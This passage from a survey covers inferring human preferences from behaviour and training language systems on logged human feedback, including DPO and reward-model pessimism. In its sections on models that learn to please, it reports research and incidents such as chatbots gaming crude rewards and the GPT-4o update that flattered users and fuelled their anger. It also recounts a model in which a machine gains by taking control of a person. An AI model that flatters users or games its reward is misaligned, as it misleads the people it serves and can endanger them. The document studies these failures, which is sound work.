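Their main example is a choice of restaurant. Someone sets off towards a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to a branch closer to where she started. She may therefore have preferred the café and failed to foresee the temptation. Someone else takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, perhaps because she foresaw the temptation.

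Evans and colleagues then gave their model a record of three outings, in which a person ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the longer route. The model assigned a 59 percent probability to her preferring the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and could explain the café visit only as a random slip. Of 50 people who judged the same record, 54 percent thought she preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. The example shows how someone could prefer the option she chooses less often. But the judges were almost evenly divided, so it doesn't show that people generally agree on how to interpret such behaviour.

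This approach avoids the impossibility result by considering only a few kinds of planner, none of which systematically aims for the opposite of what the person wants. But these planners may not include the person's actual bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An observer whose model includes only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night.

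Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated people to measure the effect of such mistakes. Treating a systematically biased person as noisily rational sometimes gave a worse estimate of their reward than ignoring their behaviour. But when the observer knew the bias, a biased person could reveal more than a perfectly rational one. In their driving example, a rational driver behaves the same whether she prefers a high or a low speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if she prefers a high speed, so this mistake reveals her preference.

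Chan and colleagues also found evidence that knowing the type of bias, but not its exact strength, was enough to do better than assuming noisy rationality. This is encouraging, since nobody will measure a person's biases exactly. But the simulated people each had one known bias, whereas real people have a mixture, including some that psychologists haven't discovered. The researchers used simulations because no one has an independent record of a real person's reward to check an estimate against.

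### Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of specifying it. They accepted the impossibility result and looked for modest assumptions that would avoid it. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This is not enough on its own, because someone who maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative, so they also assumed either that the person plans fairly well or that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

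Their simulated people moved around small grids with rewards or penalties on a few squares. A neural network learned how each person planned, and the program used it to infer the rewards. Averaged over twelve kinds of simulated person, acting on the inferred rewards collected 89.5 percent of the available reward when the network had learned from tasks with known rewards, and 86.4 percent when it had started from near-optimal planning. Learning the planner helped, since assuming noisy rationality gave 79.7 percent and assuming perfect rationality gave 67.0 percent.

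The results for simulated people without any bias show what the assumptions contributed:

| How the program modelled the planner | Share of available reward | Moves predicted correctly in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation of near-optimal planning | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned, starting from near-optimal planning | 88.5% | 63.6% |
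| Learned, with neither assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row is a practical case of the impossibility argument. When nothing constrained the planner to behave sensibly, the program predicted people's moves better than any other version but learned almost nothing about what they wanted. Prediction accuracy is a rough measure here, because several moves are often equally good. Still, anyone choosing among the four versions by their predictions alone would have picked the one with the worst learned reward.

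The first row also shows that, for people without biases, the exact calculation did about ten points better than the learned planners, which use a neural network. Shah and colleagues concluded that, at least for now, programs need a mixture of learning and explicit knowledge of human biases. They also assumed that people plan in the same way across tasks, which is a strong assumption because someone may be careful with money but careless with food.

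### When the planner is nearly right

Small errors in an observer's model of a person can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible under the standard models of behaviour. Partial identification means that the data narrow down the possible rewards without singling one out. If people are noisily rational and the observer knows their policy exactly, their behaviour reveals how they would rank all policies in the same environment. But rewards that produce the same ranking in that environment can produce different rankings if actions have different effects or future rewards count for more or less.

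Skalse and Abate (2024) studied incorrect models in a second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when their rankings are opposite. They proved that any error in the assumed discount rate or in the assumed effects of a person's actions, however small, can produce a distance of about 0.5.

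Suppose Maria usually reads after dinner instead of going for a run. Reading is worth 1 to her and running is worth 0, and she values a reward tomorrow at 0.90 times the same reward today. An observer assumes that this discount factor is 0.89. Under that assumption, one reward function that fits her behaviour gives 1 for reading, and gives −890 tonight and +1,000 tomorrow for running. Running is then worth −890 + 0.89 × 1,000 = 0, which is less than reading. With her real discount factor, the same reward function makes running worth −890 + 0.90 × 1,000 = 10, which is more than reading. A machine that adopted this reward function and planned with the correct discount factor would urge her to run every evening.

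Skalse and Abate note that if people are noisily rational, a wrong value for β doesn't change the inferred ranking of policies. In the dessert example, the wrong value would affect the estimate of how much Maria likes dessert but not of whether she likes it. Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter more. Someone who eats dessert on 50.1 percent of evenings and someone who eats it on 49.9 percent have opposite preferences but almost identical records. When a person cares so little about the choice, mistaking one preference for the other may do no harm, but the inferred reward could be a poor guide in another setting.

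These theorems describe the worst case, not the usual one. An observer could avoid the mistake about Maria's running by ruling out rewards in which large positive and negative amounts nearly cancel. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards in this way may help, but the restriction must not exclude the true reward. People often make an unpleasant effort now for a later benefit, so an observer can't simply rule out rewards of this kind.

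Better algorithms don't remove the problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reduces the calculation to standard prediction tasks, but notes that if the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, the resulting reward may not be the person's own. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends partial identification to an agent's beliefs about how the world works, to find out which actions an AI system might take in unfamiliar conditions. The same difficulty applies to people, since Maria might eat dessert because she wrongly believes it is good for her.

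### Speech, correction and common knowledge

Suppose Maria says that she wishes she ate less dessert and asks her family to lock it away. Her words are evidence of what she wants only if the observer assumes that people usually try to be truthful about their wishes. Speaking is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers it, and some planner would make a person say the opposite of what she wants. Assuming that people try to be truthful is much milder than assuming that all of Maria's choices serve her interests. Skalse and Abate also suggest combining inferences from behaviour with other sources of data.

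The assumption doesn't always resolve the question, because people may be unsure themselves. Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, reports an example from Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the restaurant model. Someone has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. Their choice could reflect a bias or the value they place on living for the moment. The person might well give one answer at the party and another the next morning. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise note that even a trivial change, such as the order of questions, can alter how people describe their own values.

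Correction is more direct evidence. If Maria tells a machine to stop hiding the dessert, the machine can treat the instruction as a sign that it has misunderstood her. But a machine that already attributes her behaviour to bias could dismiss the instruction as bias too. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a simple model in which a machine can either leave a person alone or take control of their behaviour. If the person plans imperfectly, the machine earns more of the reward it attributes to them by taking control. They acknowledge that their framework has no concept of self-determination. Even correctly separating a person's wants from their mistakes is therefore not enough to make a machine safe.

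One could also examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She stays in the hand. She may want to win and be judging by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confident manner that he will. An observer who could read her decision procedure could tell which, but would first have to know what each part of it stood for, which is a hard problem in itself with a human brain.

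Language models offer a more practical source of normative assumptions. They learn from a vast amount of writing in which people explain what they want, regret their choices and criticise one another's excuses. A model can therefore infer that someone who asks her family to lock up the cake probably wants to eat less of it, without anyone programming in a theory of temptation. The impossibility result still holds, because the model relies on human interpretations of behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. But this suggests that the assumptions people share may be easier to obtain than the argument first implies.

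The model would also learn the disagreements among those interpretations. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Even an interpretation that nearly everyone shares can be wrong about an individual, so a model that knows how most people would interpret Maria's habit might still misjudge her.

### The objection to preferences as a target

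All of these replies depend on the argument's first premise, that there is a reward to be found. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, challenges that premise. A reward function gives every outcome a number, which implies that a person can compare any two outcomes. But some values may have no common scale. Suppose Maria cherishes dessert as a family tradition and also cares about her health. She may have no settled view of how much of one she would give up for the other. A reward inferred from her choices would still contain an exchange rate between the two, but that rate would reflect how she happened to choose rather than a judgement she had made.

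Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that preferences change and depend on context, so matching them is a poor aim for a general-purpose assistant. They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. Such an assistant might serve Maria dessert when she asked for it and help her lock it away when she asked for that, without deciding which request expressed her real preference.

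Part of the objection is compatible with learning from behaviour. The paper accepts that a learned reward can suit narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another. For other cases, it suggests representations that allow several separate values or leave some options unranked. A defender of preferences could adopt these representations and give up only the claim that a single number is always enough.

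A defender could also reply that people have preferences about roles and rules. Maria may want an assistant that follows her instructions even when she is making a mistake, and a machine that aimed to satisfy her preferences would have to respect that. This reply brings the two positions closer in practice, but it requires a much richer account of preferences than most inverse reinforcement learning uses.

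Agreed standards also need interpretation. If people agree that an assistant should be "considerate", somebody still has to work out what that means when Maria asks for the cupboard key at midnight. The evidence will again be what people say and do, and inferring what they mean requires assumptions about how they express themselves. Negotiation has an advantage over silent observation because people can object to a proposed interpretation before a machine acts on it. But a negotiated standard can also be unjust, particularly if some of the people it affects had little say in it, and those people's preferences would be part of the case for changing it.

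## What logged human feedback has taught language systems

Translation services and chatbots can log how users react to each output. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) describes several reactions that could serve as a reward. Users can rate an output or click on it. A user who corrects a translation probably found something wrong with it, and one who copies or shares it unchanged probably found it good enough.

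Ratings are the most direct of these signals, but few people give them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *DRIFT* that 1 to 3 percent of users are willing to, and that those who do often have extreme opinions. Chatbot users also react in their next message, for instance by asking for a more formal version. Such messages are plentiful and can explain what was wrong, but they need interpreting. In one collection of 88,920 real conversations, GPT-4 labelled about 12 percent as containing dissatisfaction and 5 percent as containing satisfaction.

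### Systems that always give their top answer

Inverse propensity weighting requires some randomness in the logging policy, but most commercial language systems show only the output they rank as most likely, because a random alternative would often be worse. Each recorded output then has a propensity of one, and all others have zero. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, there are 30,000¹⁰⁰ possible 100-word outputs, and the log contains one per request.

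No method can guarantee good results from such a log. In practice, though, different outputs share words, so a learner can find out from the rewards which words suit which contexts. With every propensity equal to one, the weighted estimate becomes

(1/n) Σ δᵢ π(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where δᵢ is the reward, between zero and one, for output yᵢ. Maximising this has a bad side effect. Suppose the log contains a good translation of one sentence, with a reward of 0.9, and a poor translation of another, with a reward of 0.1. The estimate is highest, at 0.5, when the new system is certain to repeat both.

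Lawrence and Riezler (2018), in *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, used self-normalisation to avoid this:

Σ δᵢ π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / Σ π(yᵢ | xᵢ).

If the new system is certain to repeat both translations, this is still 0.5. But if it repeats the poor one with probability 0.1, the value rises to 0.91/1.1, or about 0.83, so training now pushes the system away from the poor translation. The log still doesn't contain a better translation to replace it.

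The sum in the denominator covers the whole log, but a neural network trains on small batches of records. Lawrence and Riezler therefore calculated this sum with a slightly older copy of the model and updated it about four times per pass through the data.

They tested the method on a program that turns questions about places into database queries. Few people could write a correct query, and nobody could easily check an answer such as the number of hotels in Paris, which was 951 in this database. The researchers instead converted each query into short statements, such as the name of the town, which a user could mark as right or wrong. Nine people judged 995 queries, taking 16 seconds each on average. The researchers also simulated a larger log of 22,765 queries by comparing each one with the correct query. The table shows accuracy (F1) on new questions:

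| Training method | Human feedback | Simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original program) | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Copying only the fully correct queries | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| Plain estimate | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| Self-normalised estimate | 58.01 | 62.91 |
| Feedback on each part of a query | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| Feedback on each part, self-normalised | 58.44 | 64.41 |

With human feedback, self-normalisation alone made no difference, and the best method gained only one point. Self-normalisation helped more with the simulated log, but simply copying the correct queries did slightly better. Only methods with feedback on each part of a query clearly beat copying, because they could also learn from partly correct queries. More detailed feedback therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the correction for always showing the top answer.

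### Star ratings and clicks at eBay

The people who judged those queries knew what they were judging. Shoppers on eBay's Spanish site could rate the translation of a product's title from one to five stars, and Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, tried to learn from about 148,000 of these ratings. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation:

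| Training method | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (a system that had never seen product titles) | 28.38 |
| Star ratings as the reward | 28.19 |
| Random ratings as the reward | 28.19 |
| Copying all logged translations | 34.47 |
| Copying only those with five stars | 34.35 |
| Copying a random selection of the same size | 34.16 |

The ratings of the logged translations were no more useful than random numbers. Training the system to copy the translations helped a great deal, but it helped about as much when the researchers ignored the ratings. The system was learning what translated product titles look like rather than which ones users preferred.

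Three bilingual experts re-rated 1,000 of the titles, and their average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers'. The experts also agreed poorly with each other, so the task was hard. Shoppers may have been rating the product, its picture or the whole purchase. For example, someone disappointed by a packet of bean seeds might give one star to a good translation of its title.

Clicks in search results were more useful. When a shopper searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles back into Spanish. Someone who searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) might see a title containing "cerradura", another Spanish word for a lock. The researchers rewarded the system for translating clicked titles with words from the shopper's query. They had 164,065 usable records.

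With this reward, the system scored 68.1 for how well its titles matched shoppers' queries, compared with 63.2 when it only copied logged translations. BLEU barely changed, rising from 34.39 to 34.52, so most of the improvement in general translation quality again came from copying. The researchers combined the reward with copying because, with the reward alone, the system would have learned to produce titles containing only the query words.

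Careful ratings can work much better than the eBay ones did. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, asked students fluent in German and English to judge 800 translations. Sixteen students rated them on a five-point scale, while 14 others chose between pairs. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is one for perfect agreement and zero for agreement no better than chance:

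| Agreement between raters | Five-point scale | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| After adjusting for each rater's use of the scale | 0.28 | not applicable |
| Only the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The last row is weak evidence that people judge more reliably on a scale than in pairs, though it is sometimes cited for that claim. It includes only eight raters for the scale (with the same adjustment) and five for the pairs, and without any filtering the two methods were equally reliable. A scale does have the practical advantage of letting researchers correct for raters who are generally harsh or generous.

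A model trained on these ratings to predict the reward of new translations helped improve a translation system by more than one BLEU point. Ratings of 800 translations by people who were paying attention to translation quality thus produced a gain that eBay's 148,000 casual ratings did not, although the comparison isn't direct because the material differed.

### Learning from the user's next message

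Recent work has concentrated on how users reply to a model's answers. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) observe that a language model can often correct its answer after reading the user's complaint. Their method trains the model to give the corrected answer the first time.

Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. The method shows the model the original question together with the objection, and asks how likely each word of the old answer is now. Each word gets the score

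log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier words) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier words),

where x is the conversation up to the question, o is the user's objection and yᵢ is the word. If the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 0.6 to 0.9, that word scores +0.4. If it lowers the probability of continuing after "YES" from 0.5 to 0.05, the continuation scores −2.3. Training then makes words with positive scores more likely and words with negative scores less likely, even when the model can't see the objection.

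This gives feedback on each word without anyone rating the answer. It also handles irrelevant messages fairly well. When a user asked for an email and then asked for 27 times 4, the scores for the email were close to zero.

The method is designed for a model's own answers, but Kleine Buening and colleagues' main tests used WildChat, a public log of conversations whose answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Correcting for this would require the probability those models gave each word, which the log doesn't include. The researchers used the logged answers without a correction and acknowledge that this biases the training. They also tried estimating the missing probabilities, but this had little effect.

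They trained several models on 14,000 conversations from a part of WildChat selected for containing feedback. For comparison, they also trained the model Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations chosen at random:

| Test of Qwen3-8B | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
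| ArenaHard, hard prompts (mathematics and programming) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The selected conversations improved every score slightly. Random ones helped less and slightly reduced performance on hard prompts. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, rising from 37.9 to 46.1, but its score on hard prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8.

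The users' messages were fairly clearly responsible for these gains, because training Qwen3-4B only to copy the logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. Copying helped at eBay because the system had never seen product titles, whereas Qwen3-4B was already better than some of the models that produced the logged answers. But AlpacaEval uses an automatic judge, so a higher score doesn't establish that WildChat's users would be more satisfied.

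The same method can adapt a model to one person. A simulated user wanted short, casual answers, and after 50 exchanges an automatic judge preferred the adapted model's answers more than 85 percent of the time. When the user's preference reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new one. This could help with outdated preferences in old logs. But the method can't distinguish a harmless request from an attempt to make the model behave badly, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer the model towards unsafe behaviour over time.

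### Rules and preference pairs

Other researchers first convert users' messages into a more structured form. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether it helps to use the content of a user's reaction, such as a request for clarification, in addition to whether the reaction was positive or negative. The content helped on short questions written by researchers, but not on longer and more complex ones. They call user feedback "noisy as a learning signal".

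In DRIFT, Wang and colleagues use complaints to identify bad answers. They pair an answer that a user complained about with a new one that the model writes after reading the complaint, and train the model to prefer the new one. Before this, they train it on 491 cases in which a user was dissatisfied with an answer and then satisfied with the revision. The table gives results for a model with 7 billion parameters:

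| Training | WildBench (real user requests) | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.66 | 37.69 | 39.73 |
| The 491 revised answers | 49.11 | 42.67 | 42.06 |
| The same, then two rounds of DRIFT on all complaints | 51.69 | 46.64 | 42.72 |
| The same, then two rounds preferring logged answers that users liked | 37.86 | 20.56 | 29.00 |

The complaints account for most of the improvement on WildBench. On AlpacaEval, the 491 revised answers had already produced most of the length-adjusted gain, which suggests that DRIFT raised the unadjusted score partly by making answers longer. The last row gives the results of an existing method that treats answers users liked as examples to imitate. A user's satisfaction shows only that an answer was good enough, and a newer model may be able to write a better one. A complaint about an old answer can remain useful for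 longer because it identifies something to avoid.

*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) turns user feedback into written rules. If a user complains that a news report about an academic paper is too technical, the rules might be to use plain language and emphasise the paper's effect on society. The model revises its answer to follow these rules, and the original and revised answers form a preference pair.

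They also describe a "signal-or-noise dilemma". Feedback that differs greatly from a model's predictions may contain valuable information the model lacks, or it may be mistaken, and the model can't distinguish the two. Their system therefore has the model predict the rules without seeing the feedback. If the predictions are close, the system trains the model directly. If they are far off, or if direct training doesn't help, it trains a separate critic that suggests changes to the model's drafts. This caution is much like pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, and it has a similar drawback, since the most surprising feedback has the least direct influence.

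A single message can also contain several kinds of feedback. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who corrects a fact, points out that the answer is too long, suggests a kitchen analogy and asks for an unrelated poem. The paper's system checks each part against the original request. Every valid answer had to get the fact right and stay within the length limit, so those corrections change the model's default behaviour. The analogy is only one of several acceptable ways to answer, so a separate component learns when such a suggestion is appropriate. The system learns nothing from the request for a poem. Without this distinction, one person's liking for kitchen analogies could affect everyone's answers.

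### Thanks for tasks that failed

All these methods assume that a user's reaction indicates whether the answer was good. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when it doesn't. Small language models worked on tasks for simulated users during the day, and each night they trained on the attempts a judge had accepted as successful. In some runs the judge was a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction, and in others it knew the true outcome.

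In one set of experiments, a model handled customer service for an airline and a shop. The customers could see the conversation but not the database, so they often couldn't tell whether the model had really changed a booking or refunded the right card. They thanked it sincerely, and the judge correctly understood that they were satisfied. Yet 80 percent of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. The table shows the share of test tasks that the larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed before and after 30 days:

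| Judge | Airline | Shop | Telephone company (never practised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
| Customers' reactions | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |

The clearest difference is on the airline tasks, where learning from customers' reactions almost destroyed the model's ability, while learning from true outcomes seems to have improved it slightly. Overall performance fell in both cases, from 23 to 4 percent with customers' reactions and from 23 to 13 percent with true outcomes. The drop with true outcomes may be because about three quarters of the lessons came from the airline. Each method had only three runs, and the difference between the two final scores was not statistically significant.

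Politeness caused a different problem in an online shop, where the simulated users knew whether they had got the right product. Some gave up and thanked the model for trying. In three of five runs, the judge mistook one to three of these thank-you messages for approval on the first night. The models in those runs almost stopped making purchases and never recovered.

Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It labeled 1 percent of polite complaints and abandoned attempts as successes, compared with 15.8 percent for the earlier version. For two weeks, four of five runs with the new judge did nearly as well as runs whose judge was given the true outcome. By day 60 they had lost most of their gains, although few of their lessons came from failed attempts. They had learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 in the runs with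 the true outcome, but Kongsilp didn't test whether this caused the decline.

Interpreting reactions better can therefore reduce the damage from politeness, but it can't recover information that the customer never had. The users were all simulated and the models were small, so the exact rates may not apply to commercial chatbots. But people who ask a chatbot for legal or medical advice often can't tell whether the advice is right, and may thank the chatbot anyway.

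### Models that learn to please

A system that learns from people's reactions may learn to get pleasant reactions instead of giving good answers. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) observed this in an early study of chatbots, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and chatbot replies and calculated rewards from the text. They rewarded the chatbots when users expressed positive feelings, typed more, continued the conversation or laughed (measured by counting each "ha"), and when the chatbots asked questions.

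Ordinary Q-learning exploited these rewards crudely. The resulting chatbot asked a question in every message, always wrote the maximum number of words and made little sense. The researchers had more success when they kept the chatbot close to a model already trained on human conversation, by maximising the expected sum of

r/c + log p(a | s) − log π(a | s).

Here r is the reward, p(a | s) is the original model's probability of the next word, π(a | s) is the chatbot's probability of that word, and c controls how much the reward matters. The last two terms penalise the chatbot for choosing words that are unlikely under the original model. Ninety crowd workers rated the chatbots on five qualities, each out of seven. The best constrained version scored 14.7 in total, compared with 11.9 for ordinary Q-learning.

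The constrained chatbots wrote sensible sentences but became more cheerful, polite and supportive. Users reacted more positively to them than to the original model but didn't rate the quality of their conversation any higher. Jaques and colleagues conclude that their rewards only partly captured what makes a good conversation. The constraint prevented nonsense, but a language model can be far too agreeable and still write text that looks natural.

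*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a similar limitation in a deployed system whose users could mark a reply with a "love" reaction. Across ten past updates, the predictions of a model trained to predict these reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with how often users gave them. But the paper warns that the model's score, used alone, would mainly reward a positive tone, and recommends combining it with separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

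OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made ChatGPT noticeably more eager to please. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and acknowledged that such behaviour could endanger users' mental health.

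One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company said the changes had weakened its primary reward signal. This is OpenAI's own explanation, and it doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

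More testing of the same kind would not necessarily have helped. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because it had done well with users in A/B tests. An A/B test can't correct a reward that favours flattery if it measures much the same user reactions that the reward was based on.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people eventually find tiresome, but it may do less about flattery they continue to enjoy. In the study of "love" reactions, users who gave more of them also tended to keep using the system longer, so a long-term measure could also reward a pleasant tone.

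## Reusing stored human comparisons to train language models

A user's reaction applies to a single answer, and users differ in how readily they praise or complain. Developers of language models therefore also collect comparisons, in which a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Each log entry holds the request, the chosen answer and the rejected one. Developers can train several models in turn on the same log, but the answers in it come from an older model.

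### From a choice to a training signal

The usual way to turn these choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that a rater prefers answer a to answer b with probability

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

This is the noisy rationality model with two options. The probability of choosing an answer depends only on the difference in reward between the two, so a reader can't tell from the log whether both answers were good or both were bad.

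A reward model is a neural network that predicts these rewards. Developers train it to maximise

Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in reward into the probability of a choice. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model write answers with a high average value of

r(a) − β log(π(a) / π₀(a)).

Here π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model, which theorists usually assume also generated the stored answers. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from π₀, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving.

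Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, does without the separate reward model. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain the step that makes this possible. For the best policy under the penalty, r(a) equals β log(π(a) / π₀(a)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a request. The constant cancels in a comparison, so the language model's own probabilities can replace the rewards, and training maximises

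Σ log σ(β log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))).

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.20, answer B 0.30 and all other answers 0.50, and a rater prefers A. Before training, π equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives a 50 percent chance of choosing A. With β = 0.1, the objective's upward pull on the network's internal score for A is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.05, and its downward pull on the score for B is the same size. Multiplying by a step size of 5 raises A's score by 0.25 and lowers B's by 0.25. A's probability then rises to 0.26, B's falls to 0.24, and the other answers stay at about 0.50. The implied chance of choosing A is now 51 percent, so further passes through the log will keep moving the scores in the same direction.

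The objective depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. It would be just as high if the model gave A a probability of 0.13 and B 0.12, and moved the remaining 0.75 to answers nobody had compared.

All these methods can start from the same log, but they are offline in different senses:

| Procedure | Answers used to train the language model | Judgements of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | stored | stored comparisons |
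| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | new | predictions based on stored comparisons |
| Training with fresh labels | new | new comparisons |

### Answers nobody judged

As training changes a language model, its answers become less like the ones the raters saw. The reward model has to estimate how good the new answers are, and training favours the ones it scores too highly. The predicted reward can then keep rising while the real quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. The toxic high dose in the hospital example caused the same kind of error.

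With comparisons, coverage also depends on which answers were compared with each other. If raters compared A with B and C with D, but never compared A or B with C or D, the log isn't enough to determine whether A is better than C. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) therefore measure coverage by the differences between compared answers. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer.

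Under this assumption, they proved that a reward model can fit the comparisons well and still lead to a bad policy. For any number of comparisons, there is a problem with four possible answers in which picking the answer with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average. A pessimistic method avoids this by scoring each policy with the least favourable set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the log. In the same problem, its loss shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons.

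This calculation is hard to carry out with a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a penalty for moving away from the starting model can serve the same purpose, and they see their analysis as justifying it. Huang and colleagues disagree because they found this KL penalty too weak to act as pessimism.

Their example has a safe answer worth 0.5, which the starting model gives half the time. Two rare answers each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons, and the remaining answer is common and worth nothing. One of the rare answers is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, but the developer doesn't know which is which. With 100 comparisons, about 13 percent of logs will contain neither rare answer, and the reward model may then pick the wrong one as the best. Their formulas give these results when it does:

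| Policy | Safe answer | Wrongly favoured answer | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.2 | 83% | 10% | 0.42 |
| KL and chi-squared penalties, β = 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

With the weaker KL penalty, training leaves the model worse than it started. Doubling β reverses most of that decline in this case, but a strong penalty also limits improvement when the reward model is right. Huang and colleagues proved that no choice of β lets DPO match their method in general.

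The difference comes from how each penalty treats rare answers. The KL penalty averages the logarithm of π(a) / π₀(a), which grows slowly, while the chi-squared penalty averages the ratio itself. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the KL penalty can let an answer become about 22,000 times as likely as before. Adding the chi-squared penalty limits this to roughly 11 times. In DPO, one changed line of code replaces the logarithm of the ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm.

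The resulting guarantee resembles the one for pessimism in offline reinforcement learning. With high probability, the learned policy falls short of any comparison policy π* by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is the average of π*(a) / π₀(a) over the answers that π* gives. C is 2 for the policy that always gives the safe answer and 200 for the policy that always gives the better rare answer, so no method could be expected to learn the second policy from 100 comparisons. The guarantee requires a good choice of β, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best one from the data. It also requires raters' choices to follow the Bradley-Terry model. They proved that no method can achieve a guarantee of this kind if preferences can take any form, including circular ones.

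Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) identified a further weakness of DPO in *The Importance of Online Data*. DPO's penalty applies only to stored answers. Suppose the starting model gives two answers half the time each and never gives a third. Because the third answer isn't in the log, DPO could cut the first two to 45 percent each and give the third 10 percent without affecting its objective, even though the KL divergence from the starting model would then be infinite. In reinforcement learning, the model would produce the third answer during training and incur the penalty.

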